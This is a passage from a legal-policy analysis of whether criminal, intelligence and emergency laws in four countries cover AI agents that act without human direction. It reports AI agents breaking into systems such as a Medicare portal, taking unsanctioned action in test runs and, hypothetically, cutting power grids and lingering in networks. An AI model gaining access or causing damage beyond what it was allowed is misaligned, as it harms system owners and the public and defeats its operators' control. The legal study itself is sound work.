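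### Reaching the people and the company behind the agent

Prosecutors could try to get around the missing intent in several ways, most obviously by arguing recklessness, since a laboratory that ignores repeated break-outs is taking a risk with other people's systems. But in hacking offences, recklessness is usually enough only for the damage. A company that ran an agent knowing it might stray was at most reckless about the access, so it would usually fall outside these offences.

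One could also argue that the company knew what would happen. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer quoted by Johnson, thinks that only the first company to suffer such an incident can say it didn't know its agents could do this. This argument has some force against a company that runs a large programme of tests. In AISI's tests, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in about one run in five, so a laboratory that repeated the tests a hundred times without changing anything could be almost certain that an agent would do so at least once.

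Kajunju's argument goes too far if it treats knowledge of a risk as knowledge of a particular crime. A firm that builds many bridges can predict that some of its workers will die, but prosecutors do not charge it with knowingly killing them. The CFAA also requires intentional access, so knowing that an agent might gain access is not enough.

*Autonomous Hacking* (2026), an advisory on the CFAA by the law firm Alston & Bird, considers wilful blindness, a doctrine that treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. Under the US Supreme Court's 2011 test, a defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A laboratory that switched off its logs to avoid learning where its agents went might qualify. OpenAI's review of billions of runs is closer to the opposite of wilful blindness, although it came after the break-ins. Alston & Bird thinks the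 doctrine could matter most when a user gives a capable agent broad or vague instructions and unauthorised access is a foreseeable result. Ignored warnings, disabled safeguards and excessive permissions would strengthen such a case.

Under the older doctrine of innocent agency, a person who commits a crime through someone blameless is guilty as if they had acted alone. In the English case of *R v Michael* (1840), a mother gave a nurse poison for her baby and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, where the nurse's five-year-old son found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, even though the poison had reached the baby in a way she had not planned. The case is a good analogy for a criminal whose AI agent finds an unexpected way to do what the criminal wanted. The doctrine does not support a case against OpenAI, because it requires the person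 behind the innocent agent to have the guilty mind.

If the defendant is a company, a court also has to decide whose state of mind counts as the company's. English law has traditionally required a "directing mind", such as a director, to personally have the state of mind the offence requires. Parliament has been extending this to senior managers, starting with economic crimes in 2023. In the United States, a company is generally liable for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for its benefit. Both approaches start with a guilty human, and there may not be one in the known incidents. HSF Kramer considers it an open question whether courts might treat an agent like an employee who "goes rogue" and make the company vicariously liable.

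Australia's Criminal Code is more flexible. A court can attribute intention or knowledge to a company that authorised or permitted an offence, and a corporate culture that tolerated breaking the law can be evidence of this. A prosecutor could argue that an employee caused the access by starting the agent and that the company's culture established its intention. This is probably the best argument for convicting a laboratory of hacking under present law, but it would be novel, and it depends on what the company had tolerated beforehand. OpenAI's agents broke into the Medicare portal in June, before the public knew of any comparable break-in, so a prosecutor would have to find earlier internal warnings. A laboratory that carried on in the same way after the disclosures of July and August would find it much harder to deny having such a culture.

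Negligence would suit these incidents well, but it is not enough for any of the hacking offences discussed here. It becomes relevant if somebody dies, because a company can then be guilty of corporate manslaughter in Britain if the way it organises its activities grossly breaches a duty of care and causes the death, with its senior managers playing a substantial part. If the blackout killed hospital patients, this might be a better charge than sabotage or hacking, because nobody would have to have intended the death or the break-in. AustLII's *Computer-Based Crime* describes Australian offences that punish a failure to act, in this case by hosting providers that do not report or remove certain violent material. No comparable offence currently covers a developer that fails to control an AI agent.

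### Is existing law enough?

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, argued for criminal liability at a Senate hearing around the end of September 2026. He proposed replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on OpenAI's summer incidents. According to Johnson, Ohm said the document would then read "like a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt".

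This is a fair complaint about the law, but replacing the agent with a human employee also adds the missing element of intent. An employee who broke into Hugging Face would have intended to do so, and American law would attribute the crime to the employer. The law doesn't recognise any state of mind in the agent, so there is no crime to attribute.

Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson he would not bring a CFAA charge over these incidents under the current statute. He also doubted that an amendment would help, since such laws are supposed to be technology neutral. Bailey helped develop the department's policy against prosecuting security researchers who act in good faith. Weakening the intent requirement for everyone could put those researchers at risk of prosecution again.

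Lawyers who have examined the elements of these offences in detail mostly agree that intent is the obstacle. Blaine Hattie, an Australian lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), calls AI agents "a poor fit" for unauthorised-access offences. The prosecution would have to prove the intention or knowledge of whoever deployed the agent, which Hattie expects to be very difficult when the operator neither directed nor foresaw the act. Sokhansanj suggests that Congress may need to act. Rossini's *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (2026) finds that the liability gaps are especially important for model developers.

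Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that Australia should prosecute OpenAI. Walsh called the company's cybersecurity "woeful" and said it could have prevented the hacks by disconnecting its machines from the internet. If Walsh is right, OpenAI was negligent, but negligence would not satisfy section 478.1. Dana McKay of RMIT University objected to the word "misaligned" because developers program the models to overcome obstacles. That objection comes closer to an argument about what OpenAI foresaw, and a prosecutor would need documents to support it.

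Courts may be more willing to hold companies liable in civil cases. Alston & Bird discusses a lawsuit in which Amazon accused Perplexity, an AI company, of using its browser agent to enter customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. The customers had agreed, but Amazon had expressly told Perplexity to stop. A court found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims and granted an injunction, which is on hold while Perplexity appeals. The court relied heavily on Amazon's withdrawal of permission and did not ask whether a human had directed each visit.

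A government could therefore tell AI developers in writing that their agents may not enter its non-public systems. After such a notice, a developer could hardly claim it believed it had permission. The notice would be less useful against an accident like the Medicare intrusion, because OpenAI says it did not intend what its agent did, whereas Perplexity meant its agent to visit Amazon.

Other people Johnson interviewed preferred fines from the Federal Trade Commission, civil lawsuits, state regulators or new laws. None of these would require proof of a criminal state of mind beyond reasonable doubt, although a plaintiff suing under the CFAA would still have to address intent.

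### The Medicare incident

Prime Minister Albanese initially treated prosecution as a real possibility. *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026), an Associated Press story published by Broadband Breakfast, reports that the inquiry was to examine whether OpenAI could be criminally charged. Information Age quoted Albanese as saying, "There will obviously be legal consequences on it."

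By November, OpenAI appeared to have avoided criminal penalties. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese did not answer directly when asked on 10 November whether this was because the company had not technically broken the law. But the government's plans suggest that it saw a gap in the law. Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said the criminal law should never leave room for an argument that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". PM&C's review called for regulation with "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct" and recommended considering criminal law reform, with a "failure to prevent" offence as one option.

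Section 478.1 gives a plausible legal reason for the lack of charges. OpenAI is a legal person, it probably caused the access by running the agent, and at least some of the data was not public. But nothing disclosed so far shows that anyone at the company intended the access or knew about it at the time. There may also have been practical reasons, since the damage was minor and most of the evidence was in the United States.

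If a government could easily convict OpenAI under the existing Code, it would have less need for a new offence, though it might still want one for future cases. Any new offence would probably not apply to the June intrusion, because legislatures rarely make past conduct criminal.

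## How far threat definitions have been stretched before

Since 2001, legislators and judges have already dealt with threats whose culprits were not the kind a statute's drafters expected: a suspected terrorist with no known group, smugglers with no hostility toward Australia, and protesters who did great economic damage with little violence. In some cases the legislature changed the definition, and in others a court decided how broadly the existing one applied.

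### A terrorist without a group

In August 2001, a flight school in Minnesota reported a student, Zacarias Moussaoui, to the FBI, and immigration officers detained him. FBI agents suspected he was planning an attack and wanted to search his laptop. For a FISA order, they needed probable cause that he was an agent of a foreign power. FBI headquarters was not satisfied that they had tied him to a terrorist group, so the bureau never asked the FISA court. It got a search warrant for the laptop only after the attacks of 11 September.

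Congress responded in December 2004 with the "lone wolf" amendment. A foreigner who engaged in or prepared for international terrorism now counted as an "agent of a foreign power" (Bazan and Yeh, 2006, *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004*). Investigators no longer had to link that person to a group or state. The amendment did not extend to United States persons, and it did not change the procedure for getting an order.

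Moussaoui was not a lone wolf; he later pleaded guilty to conspiring with al-Qaeda. But in August 2001 the FBI lacked evidence of a group, and it may also have misread the law. A congressional inquiry found that FBI staff wrongly thought FISA required a link to a recognised foreign power, although the statute already covered any group engaged in international terrorism.

The amendment is therefore a better precedent for an AI incident of unknown source than for one that nobody directed. If investigators can't find out who is running the agent in Singapore, a similar clause would let them start without identifying a foreign power. A milder version, which Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed in 2003 and the Senate voted down, might suit them even better. It would have let the FISA court presume that a foreign terrorist was working for a foreign power. A similar presumption could cover the first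 days of an AI incident and end once the operator's records explained what had happened.

Neither version would cover an agent with no directing human. Congress dropped the requirement of a group but still required a human with an apparent purpose, because FISA defines international terrorism as violent or dangerous acts that seem intended, for example, to intimidate civilians. To cover the agent in Singapore, Congress would have to drop the human and the purpose as well. Civil liberties organizations already thought dropping the group requirement went too far. The foreign link is the main justification for letting the government use FISA instead of an ordinary criminal warrant, and that justification would be weaker still if the target were the staff of a Californian company.

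As of late 2019, the government had never used the lone wolf clause. Congress still postponed its expiry seven times, according to the statutory notes reproduced by Counsel Stack. The clause lapsed on 15 March 2020, except for investigations that had already begun. *Origins and Impact of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) Provisions* (Liu, 2021) notes that two powers dating from 2001 expired on the same day, one for "roving" wiretaps and one for obtaining "any tangible thing". Congress was arguing about FISA as a whole at the time, and the lone wolf clause was a minor part of the argument.

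The amendment went unused for fifteen years, which suggests that investigators could usually find a link to a group or get a criminal warrant. Supporters could answer that the power is worth having as a backup even if it is never used. The amendment still supports passing new legislation over reading existing law broadly, because Congress did not expect the FISA court to overlook a missing link to a group. Its disuse also gives officials a reason to check, before they ask for a similar clause, that existing powers would have failed in the incident they have in mind.

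### Smugglers who meant Australia no harm

Australia's 2010 amendment addressed a different gap. The government wanted ASIO to help stop people smugglers from bringing asylum seekers to Australia by boat, but the threats then listed in the definition of "security" did not describe smugglers well. Smugglers work for money, and they usually have no foreign state behind them, no political objective and no wish to damage Australia.

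Schedule 2 of Australia's *Anti-People Smuggling and Other Measures Act 2010* expanded the definition to include protecting territorial and border integrity from serious threats. According to the government's explanatory memorandum, as quoted by a Senate committee, the old definition did "not specifically encompass border security issues", so ASIO had "limited capacity" to work on threats such as people smuggling. "Limited" implies that ASIO could already do some of this work, presumably when it suspected that a terrorist was using the same route.

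Because the government went to Parliament rather than telling ASIO to read the existing clauses broadly, critics at least had a chance to object. In April 2010, the Australian Privacy Foundation (2010) told the Senate committee that it had serious concerns about a "radical expansion of ASIO's powers", but it kept its submission very brief for lack of time. The Act received assent on 31 May.

This precedent helps the case for having ASIO work on undirected AI agents. It shows that a legislature can treat something as a security threat even if the people responsible are not hostile to the country. Parliament also described what it wanted to protect without listing who might threaten it, and used the word "serious" to exclude trivial cases. A clause protecting essential computer systems from serious threats could follow the same pattern.

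But the amendment makes it harder to argue that ASIO needs no new clause. If Parliament thought it had to change the definition to cover smugglers, who at least act deliberately, a court would want to know why the old definition already covered an AI agent that nobody directed. ASIO could reply that legislatures sometimes amend a statute just to remove doubt, and the phrase "not specifically" gives that reply some support.

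The smugglers were also people, with plans that an intelligence service could uncover. ASIO's 2009–10 annual report (ASIO 2010) says its border work would focus on helping the wider government effort against people smuggling. The report still describes ASIO's role as defending the country against "nations, groups or individuals" who seek to harm it. An informant can tell ASIO when a boat will leave, but nobody at OpenAI could have warned ASIO about the Medicare intrusion, because nobody there had planned one. A new clause would give ASIO a mandate over such incidents, but its usual methods would be no better suited to them.

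### Deference in Rehman

Because British statutes leave "national security" undefined, judges have had to decide how far the phrase extends. The leading case is the House of Lords' *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. Rehman* (2001). Shafiq Ur Rehman, a Pakistani minister of religion working in Oldham, had applied to stay in Britain permanently. In December 1998 the Home Secretary refused and announced plans to deport him, alleging involvement with an Islamist terrorist organisation. MI5 thought that Rehman and his followers were unlikely to commit violence in Britain, but that his activities supported terrorism in the Indian subcontinent.

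Rehman appealed to the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a tribunal that can hear secret evidence, and won in 1999. The commission was not satisfied that the allegations were true. It also held that a person offends against national security by engaging in, promoting or encouraging violence "targeted at" Britain, its system of government or its people. Violence against a foreign government also counted if that government was likely to retaliate against Britain.

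The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, thought this far too narrow. Lord Slynn held that a threat to national security could be indirect and that a "real possibility" of harm to the country was enough. The Home Secretary could act as a precaution and was "in the best position to judge what national security requires". Rehman's lawyers had pointed to the list of threats in MI5's own statute, arguing that a decision based on MI5's advice could not go beyond MI5's remit. This did not persuade the Lords. They gave judgment a month after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Lord Steyn wrote that he had made up his mind before the attacks, but that they "reinforce compellingly" his conclusion.

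*Rehman* helps MI5 with a stray AI agent because the agent need not be aiming at Britain to threaten national security. If an American company's research agent might shut down British hospitals, the threat would still count even if the agent was only looking for data. Lord Slynn wrote that attacks on other states might affect Britain's safety "whatever the objectives of the terrorist", which suggests that the effect on the country matters more than the attacker's motive.

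The Lords were still discussing terrorists. The harm in *Rehman* was indirect because the alleged violence was aimed at another country, and nobody asked whether harm without human aim could threaten national security. The case also concerned deportation, where the Home Secretary has broad discretion to decide what is "conducive to the public good". Lord Steyn emphasised that Rehman was subject to immigration control and not in the same position as a British citizen. A judge asked to approve a warrant against a British software company might well defer less to the government.

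Even in deportation cases, Lord Slynn said, ministers cannot use national security to justify deporting someone for just any reason, and they must prove specific past acts on the balance of probabilities. If a minister called the Medicare intrusion a threat to national security, a court would expect some evidence that the technique could do real damage elsewhere.

British courts have not abandoned this approach. In *U3 v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), the UK Supreme Court reconsidered *Rehman* and a later ruling on how the commission should handle disputes about national security assessments. The appellant had lost her British citizenship after travelling to Syria. Khan reports in *Supreme Court*, a summary of the case, that the justices unanimously dismissed her appeal and found that the commission had approached the issues properly.

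### The Canadian protests of 2022

At the end of January 2022, hundreds of vehicles blocked central Ottawa in a protest against COVID-19 rules, and other protesters closed border crossings. On 14 February the government declared a public order emergency under the Emergencies Act. It then banned some assemblies and required banks to freeze the accounts of designated people. The Act allows such a declaration only if the government has reasonable grounds to believe that the emergency arises from "threats to the security of Canada", a phrase taken from the statute that governs the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS).

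Only paragraph (c) of that definition, which covers serious violence for a political or similar objective, was relevant. CSIS had assessed that the protests were not a threat under its statute, although its director eventually agreed with the decision to declare an emergency. In January 2024, Justice Richard Mosley of the Federal Court ruled that the declaration was unreasonable and beyond the government's powers. A three-judge panel of the Federal Court of Appeal unanimously agreed in *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026).

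The government had argued that the borrowed definition could have a wider meaning in an emergency statute because Cabinet and CSIS have different jobs. The judges pointed out that nine other federal statutes, including the Income Tax Act and the Citizenship Act, borrow the same definition. If context could change its meaning, it might end up with as many as eleven. They also found it odd to suggest a lower threshold for emergency powers than for intelligence work, since emergency powers interfere far more with civil liberties.

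Because other statutes borrow the CSIS definition, a judge who accepted a reading broad enough to cover AI agents would have to consider how it affected those statutes. If "sabotage" covered accidental damage by software, for example, Cabinet could more easily declare a public order emergency after an accident. Parliament would face the same problem if it amended the definition without checking each of those statutes.

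The government also argued that putting critical infrastructure out of use was as dangerous as damaging it and should count as serious violence against property. The judges accepted that destroying infrastructure could qualify, for example if it cut off the energy needed to heat homes. But the government had relied mainly on lost trade and possible shortages, and the judges held that treating these as violence would "stretch beyond rationality" the meaning of the words. CSIS would therefore struggle to call it serious violence if an AI agent switched off part of the power grid without breaking anything, and the missing political objective would be a separate obstacle.

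*Rehman* and the Canadian ruling are easier to reconcile than they seem. In both, the judges left policy choices to the government. The Canadian judges, though, distinguished the decision to declare an emergency, which deserved a lot of deference, from the legal conditions the government had to meet first. They said the government's case for deference on those conditions "could well have carried the day" if Canada's Parliament had not defined a public order emergency. British ministers get more room largely because the UK Parliament did not define national security. The argument that a government may act before violence breaks out succeeded in *Rehman* but failed in Canada because the government had not met the definition.

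Under Canada's older War Measures Act, a government proclamation was conclusive evidence that an emergency existed, so courts could not review it. In 1988, Parliament replaced that rule with a stricter test of "reasonable grounds" so that people could challenge the government in court. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026) observes that deference to emergency declarations was long the norm in common law courts.

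Paul Rouleau, the judge who led the public inquiry into the emergency, concluded in 2023 that the government had met the threshold, and noted that words such as "threat" and "serious" leave room for reasonable disagreement. The appeal judges answered that the CSIS definition had made "threat" much more specific. Justice Mosley admitted he might have supported the declaration had he been in the government's place. He also had some sympathy with the view that a definition written to restrain a security service is a poor test for declaring an emergency, but held that a court cannot rewrite the definition. Both courts said any change was up to Parliament.

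The protests are an imperfect analogy for AI agents because they involved many people with a political cause. The dispute was over how violent the protests were, whereas an undirected agent's actions lack a human purpose. The appeal judges worried that a broad reading would stifle people who block pipelines or railways to advance a cause. That worry doesn't apply to AI agents, which have no right to protest. But the judges also relied on the text, and the words about purpose in paragraph (c) are as clear as "serious violence".

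On 22 October 2026, the Supreme Court of Canada agreed to hear the government's appeal, along with cross-appeals by two civil liberties groups. CP24's *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026) reports the government's complaint that the lower courts had second-guessed it with the benefit of hindsight. The Court's docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026) lists deadlines for written arguments from February to May 2027 but no hearing date yet. The justices could rule for the government by giving it more deference on the facts, without changing what the definition means. Until they rule, Canadian officials should assume that a court will hold them to the definition's wording.

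### The tariff ruling in the United States

The American ruling is about what the government may do once it has declared an emergency. President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits and imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA). The Act allows a President to "regulate" the "importation" of property in which foreigners have an interest. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), six of the nine US Supreme Court justices held that those words do not authorise tariffs.

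Chief Justice Roberts noted that 16 other words separate "regulate" from "importation" in IEEPA. The statute gives the President a long list of specific powers but never mentions tariffs or duties, and no President had used it to impose a tariff in its half century of existence. The government could not identify any other statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax.

Roberts also relied on the "major questions" doctrine, under which judges expect Congress to use clear words when it grants an extraordinary power. He refused the government's request for an exception for emergency statutes, quoting a 1952 warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies", but only two other justices joined that part of the opinion. Three more reached the same result by ordinary interpretation. Government lawyers therefore cannot count on courts to accept a weak reading of a statute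 because there is an emergency, though a majority has not ruled out special treatment for emergencies.

The justices did not decide whether drug trafficking or trade deficits were the kind of threat that IEEPA requires, so a President could still declare an emergency over AI agents attacking from abroad. Whether the President could then take a particular measure would depend on how closely it resembled earlier uses of the statute. Forbidding Americans to do business with a foreign host that kept a dangerous agent running would be a fairly ordinary sanction. A levy on AI companies to compensate victims would look much more like a tax and would probably fail.

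It is harder to judge whether a President could use IEEPA to order an American company to shut down its model. The order would not be a tax, and IEEPA lists "direct and compel" among the President's powers, so the government would have a better argument than it had for tariffs. But the order would still require a foreign interest in the property concerned, and a court would take into account any lack of precedent for using IEEPA in that way. The ruling does not stop a President from treating AI agents as a new kind of threat, but if the response requires a new kind of power, new legislation would be a safer basis for it.

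### Acting before the courts decide

Courts often correct a government long after it has acted. The Canadian emergency lasted nine days, and the first ruling against it came almost two years later. The Congressional Research Service notes that the lower courts paused their rulings against the tariffs, which stayed in effect until the Supreme Court's decision. An official facing an AI agent that is shutting down hospitals might therefore be tempted to stretch the definition of a threat, stop the agent and argue about the legality later.

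That would be hard to criticise if the alternative were letting patients die, but it would not make the reading lawful, and people whose rights the state infringed could still sue. The quality of the official's evidence would also matter. In Canada, the memorandum recommending the emergency declaration contained a caveat that its conclusion about security threats "may be vulnerable to challenge". It also contained a promise to send the Prime Minister a more detailed threat assessment separately, but nobody had written one. The appeal judges counted the missing assessment against the government, which had gone beyond CSIS's view of the law without waiting for another assessment to support its own view.

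## Using laws triggered by the damage, whoever caused it

Officials may not need to stretch a threat definition to cover an AI incident, because all four countries also have statutes with event-based triggers, which depend mainly on the damage. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*, a short government guide, traces the British statute to the fuel crisis and floods of 2000 and the foot-and-mouth outbreak of 2001. Ministers wanted one framework for both the fuel crisis, which protesting hauliers and farmers caused, and the floods, which nobody caused.

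These laws mostly give ministers and civil agencies powers to protect or restore a service, and they generally apply whether or not a human directed the AI agent. They do not extend the mandate of MI5, CSIS, ASIO or the FBI.

### Four sets of powers

Part 2 of the *Civil Contingencies Act 2004* lets the British government make temporary regulations in an emergency. Canada's *Emergencies Act* (1988) provides for several kinds of emergency. The relevant one is the "public welfare emergency", which includes accidents and is separate from the public order emergency that Cabinet declared in 2022.

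Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* covers assets such as large power networks, major ports and hospitals with intensive care units. In a serious incident, the government can direct the companies that run them. As a last resort, it can send in the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, to work on the affected computers. The U.S. Code's *Declaration* concerns "significant incidents" affecting computer systems.

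| Law | Threshold of harm | Who decides | How long | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK emergency regulations | An event or situation threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, in one region or more | The King in Council, or a senior minister if waiting would cause serious delay | 30 days, but they lapse seven days after reaching Parliament unless both Houses approve | Almost anything an Act of Parliament could do, including requisitioning or destroying property |
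| Canadian public welfare emergency | Danger to life or property, social disruption or a breakdown in essential supplies, serious enough to be a national emergency | Cabinet, after consulting the affected provinces | 90 days, renewable | Requisitioning property, directing people to provide essential services, controlling supplies, evacuation |
| Australian serious incident powers | An impact on a critical infrastructure asset, plus a material risk of serious prejudice to social or economic stability, defence or national security | The responsible minister in person. The Prime Minister and Defence Minister must agree before ASD intervenes | 20 days, renewable | Demanding information, directing companies, ASD intervention |
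| US significant incident declaration | Actual or likely demonstrable harm to national security interests, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties or public health and safety | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the National Cyber Director | 120 days, renewable | Federal coordination, money and technical help |

None of these thresholds sets a minimum number of deaths or a minimum cost, so the decision-maker has to judge how serious the harm is. Each law also has a last-resort condition. Canada's cabinet can declare an emergency only if no other federal law can deal with the situation effectively. The Australian minister must be satisfied that no existing regulatory system could provide a "practical and effective response". The British test is easier to meet, because it requires only that existing legislation "might be insufficiently effective".

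The British powers are also the widest. Emergency regulations can change other statutes, although they must be proportionate and cannot ban strikes, amend the Human Rights Act or create an offence that carries more than three months in prison. At the other extreme, the U.S. Code's *Declaration of a Significant Incident* describes the aim of the American provisions as "voluntary assistance" to those affected. A declaration releases money and expert help but does not let the Secretary give companies orders.

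Australia's powers escalate in stages. Once the minister is satisfied that the threshold is met, officials can demand information from the companies that own or run the asset. They can order a company to do something else only if it is unwilling or unable to take all reasonable steps itself, and disobeying the order can lead to two years in prison. ASD can intervene only if such an order would not work. The minister can authorise any of these measures orally if written authorisation would take too long.

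### Where an actor comes back in

Although events trigger these laws, some of their definitions refer to actors. The Australian Act defines a "cyber security incident" as "acts, events or circumstances" involving unauthorised access to computer data or unauthorised interference with a computer. Events and circumstances need no actor. But under section 12N, access "by a person" is unauthorised if that person is not entitled to cause it. Since an AI agent is not a person, a lawyer could argue that its access is never unauthorised in this sense.

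The argument fails if somebody is running the agent. The person only has to cause the access, and a company that starts an agent probably causes what the agent does. Section 12N does not require intention or knowledge, and those requirements were the main obstacles under hacking law. It is also "immaterial whether the person can be identified", so the operator can be unknown.

An agent that nobody runs is harder to cover. The government could argue that whoever released the agent still caused the access, but this becomes less convincing the longer the agent has survived without them. If a court rejected that argument, the government would lose ASD's intervention and the duty to report, which depend on a "cyber security incident". It would keep the minister's other emergency powers, which require only an "incident". The Act doesn't define that word, which could also cover events such as a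 burst dam.

Section 32 of the Australian Act lets the minister direct an infrastructure operator if there is a risk of something "prejudicial to security". "Security" there has the same meaning as in ASIO's statute, and the minister first needs an adverse security assessment of the operator. Officials therefore can't use section 32 to avoid the dispute over whether sabotage requires a purpose.

In Canada, a public welfare emergency must result from a natural phenomenon, a disease, or an "accident or pollution", and the word "accident" is difficult to interpret. If a research agent blacked out a city and nobody wanted it to, people would naturally call that an accident. In *Fenton v Thorley* (1903), a British case about an injured worker, the House of Lords described an accident as a mishap that was "not expected or designed". Under that definition, a blackout might not count as an accident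 if the developer expected it because its agents had already caused blackouts in tests, but the developer's expectation would be a strange reason to deny the public emergency help.

The word "accident" fits badly if the agent's source is unknown. If a hostile state ordered the blackout, it was not an accident, and Cabinet would have to consider a public order emergency, which depends on the CSIS threat definition. Cabinet needs reasonable grounds for whichever kind of emergency it declares, and on the first day it may not have them for either. After the court rulings on the 2022 protests, it should not expect judges to overlook this. A criminal's use of an agent to extort money could also fit neither kind, because the harm would be deliberate but have no political objective. Of the four laws, only the *Emergencies Act* may therefore still require officials to find out whether a human directed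 the harm before they can act.

The British definition of an emergency has three parts: threats to human welfare, threats to the environment, and "war, or terrorism" that threatens the country's security. The last part depends on who acted, so a minister would be wrong to use it for an AI agent that no human directed. Ministers could instead use the human welfare part, which covers disruption to supplies of money, food, water, energy or fuel, and to communications, transport and health services, whoever causes it. It does not cover stolen data. With Parliament's approval, ministers can add only other supplies, systems, facilities or services whose disruption would count.

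The U.S. Code's definition of "incident" is much more neutral about who caused the harm than its definition of "cybersecurity threat". An incident is an "occurrence" that jeopardises information or an information system without lawful authority. When the Secretary declares a significant incident, the notice to Congress must name the perpetrator only "if known". A cybersecurity threat requires an action that may result in an "unauthorized effort to adversely impact" a system or its information.

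The Medicare agent tried to obtain data it had no permission to see, which is an effort to breach confidentiality whatever the reason for it. An "effort" to do harm does suggest a harmful aim, and the agent was only trying to finish a study. The first action doesn't have to be hostile either, since it only has to be one that "may result in" such an effort. On that reading, starting a badly contained agent would qualify.

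This definition matters most to companies that want to defend themselves and warn others. Hunton's *Congress Extends Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Through September 2026*, a law firm's summary, explains that the 2015 statute gives legal protection for sharing information about threats, monitoring networks and operating defensive measures. A hospital unsure whether a stray agent counts as a threat can point to the flaw the agent used, because the definition of "security vulnerability" doesn't require an actor. However, the statute first expired in September 2025 and has depended on short extensions since. The House approved an extension to 11 December 2026, according to Alger's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Temporarily Extended* (2026).

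### A power cut affecting 60,000 homes

Suppose an AI agent of unknown origin gets into the control systems of a regional electricity network with 400,000 customers in winter and cuts off 60,000 homes for 18 hours. Hospitals switch to generators, nobody dies, and the network's own engineers restore the supply. Investigators find no operator behind the agent. The same thing happens in each of the four countries.

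The Australian Act applies most readily. An electricity network is a critical asset if it serves at least 100,000 customers. This threshold is for the size of the network, not the outage, so the network would count even if the agent had cut off only 600 homes. A blackout of an entire network serving 80,000 customers would normally fall outside the Act, although more people would lose power.

The blackout is a cyber security incident because the agent interfered with computers, presumably on an unidentified person's account. If the reporting rules cover the network, the company that runs it would have to report the blackout within 12 hours of becoming aware of it, because it has disrupted an essential service. The company would have 72 hours to report an incident with a less serious impact.

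It is more doubtful that the Australian emergency powers would apply. A cold night for 60,000 households is unlikely to seriously prejudice the "social or economic stability of Australia or its people". But the minister needs only a material risk of such harm, so evidence that the agent had also got into other networks could change the answer. Officials could then demand information from the company, but they could not order it to act, because it restored the power on its own and so is neither unwilling nor unable to respond.

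In the United States, the blackout is clearly an incident and probably a significant one, since the harm to the economy or public safety must be demonstrable but has no minimum size. The Secretary still could not declare it, because a declaration requires that other available resources are likely to be insufficient, and the network's engineers needed no help.

The British definition covers energy supplies, even if only one region is affected, but the damage might not count as "serious". In November 2021, Storm Arwen cut power to about a million British homes, some for more than a week, and the government made no emergency regulations. With electricity restored after 18 hours, ministers would also struggle to explain why they urgently needed new powers. They would have a better case if engineers found the agent still inside the network, because an emergency that is "about to occur" also qualifies.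 Regulations could then require other networks to disconnect their remote access until someone had removed the agent.

Canada's threshold is the hardest to meet. If the effects are mainly in one province, Cabinet cannot declare a public welfare emergency until the province says it cannot cope, and few provinces would say that about an incident affecting about 60,000 homes. In January 1998, an ice storm left millions of people in Quebec and Ontario without electricity, some of them for weeks, and the federal government sent troops without using the *Emergencies Act*.

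Now suppose the agent cuts off power to two million homes across two provinces or states for four days. Water pumps stop and hospitals run short of generator fuel. The harm would probably meet the threshold in all four countries, but in Canada, Cabinet would still have to decide whether the blackout was an accident.

The two storms suggest that governments rarely use these powers for power cuts, even very large ones. But once a storm has passed, repair crews know what they have to fix, whereas an agent may still be in the network and could undo the repairs or move to another network. A government could therefore reasonably use these powers for a smaller blackout if an agent caused it, provided the evidence showed a real risk of more blackouts.

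### The Medicare incident under the same laws

The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal met almost none of these thresholds. It did meet the basic definition of a cyber security incident, because OpenAI is a legal person and had no right to cause the access. The Australian Act counts a loss of confidentiality as an impact, so the intrusion could have had an impact even though the portal kept working.

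The portal's ownership is an obstacle because an asset that belongs to the Commonwealth is not a critical infrastructure asset unless the government has prescribed it in rules or the minister has declared it one. The minister's declarations are private, so outsiders can't rule one out. A commercial provider's servers could also qualify if the provider knew it was using them mainly to hold important government data, such as personal information about at least 20,000 people. But the Medicare portal published statistics, and the agent apparently reached no patient records.

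Even if the portal had qualified, such a minor intrusion would not have seriously prejudiced the country's stability. The duty to report would not have helped either, because it falls on the organisation responsible for the asset, which would have been Services Australia, and not on OpenAI, which knew about the intrusion first.

A similar intrusion in Britain would not disrupt anything on the human welfare list, because a statistics portal is not a health service that patients depend on. In Canada, it would count as an accident but not as an emergency.

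Only the American definition comes close to covering such an intrusion. Its list of harms includes "public confidence" and "foreign relations", and a public rebuke from a prime minister is some evidence of damage to both. The Secretary of Homeland Security could therefore plausibly call a similar intrusion significant, but could not declare a significant incident without also finding that ordinary resources were insufficient. A separate American law on incident reporting is stricter about near misses and excludes any occurrence that "imminently, but not actually" jeopardises a system.

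PM&C's review concluded that the incident's importance lay "less in its immediate cyber impacts" than in what it revealed about Australia's preparedness. Laws with harm thresholds are poorly suited to an incident that matters mainly as a warning. The review recommended that the government consider requiring AI developers to report misaligned behaviour within a set time, a duty that would apply before damage reached any threshold.

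### Acting late and for a short time

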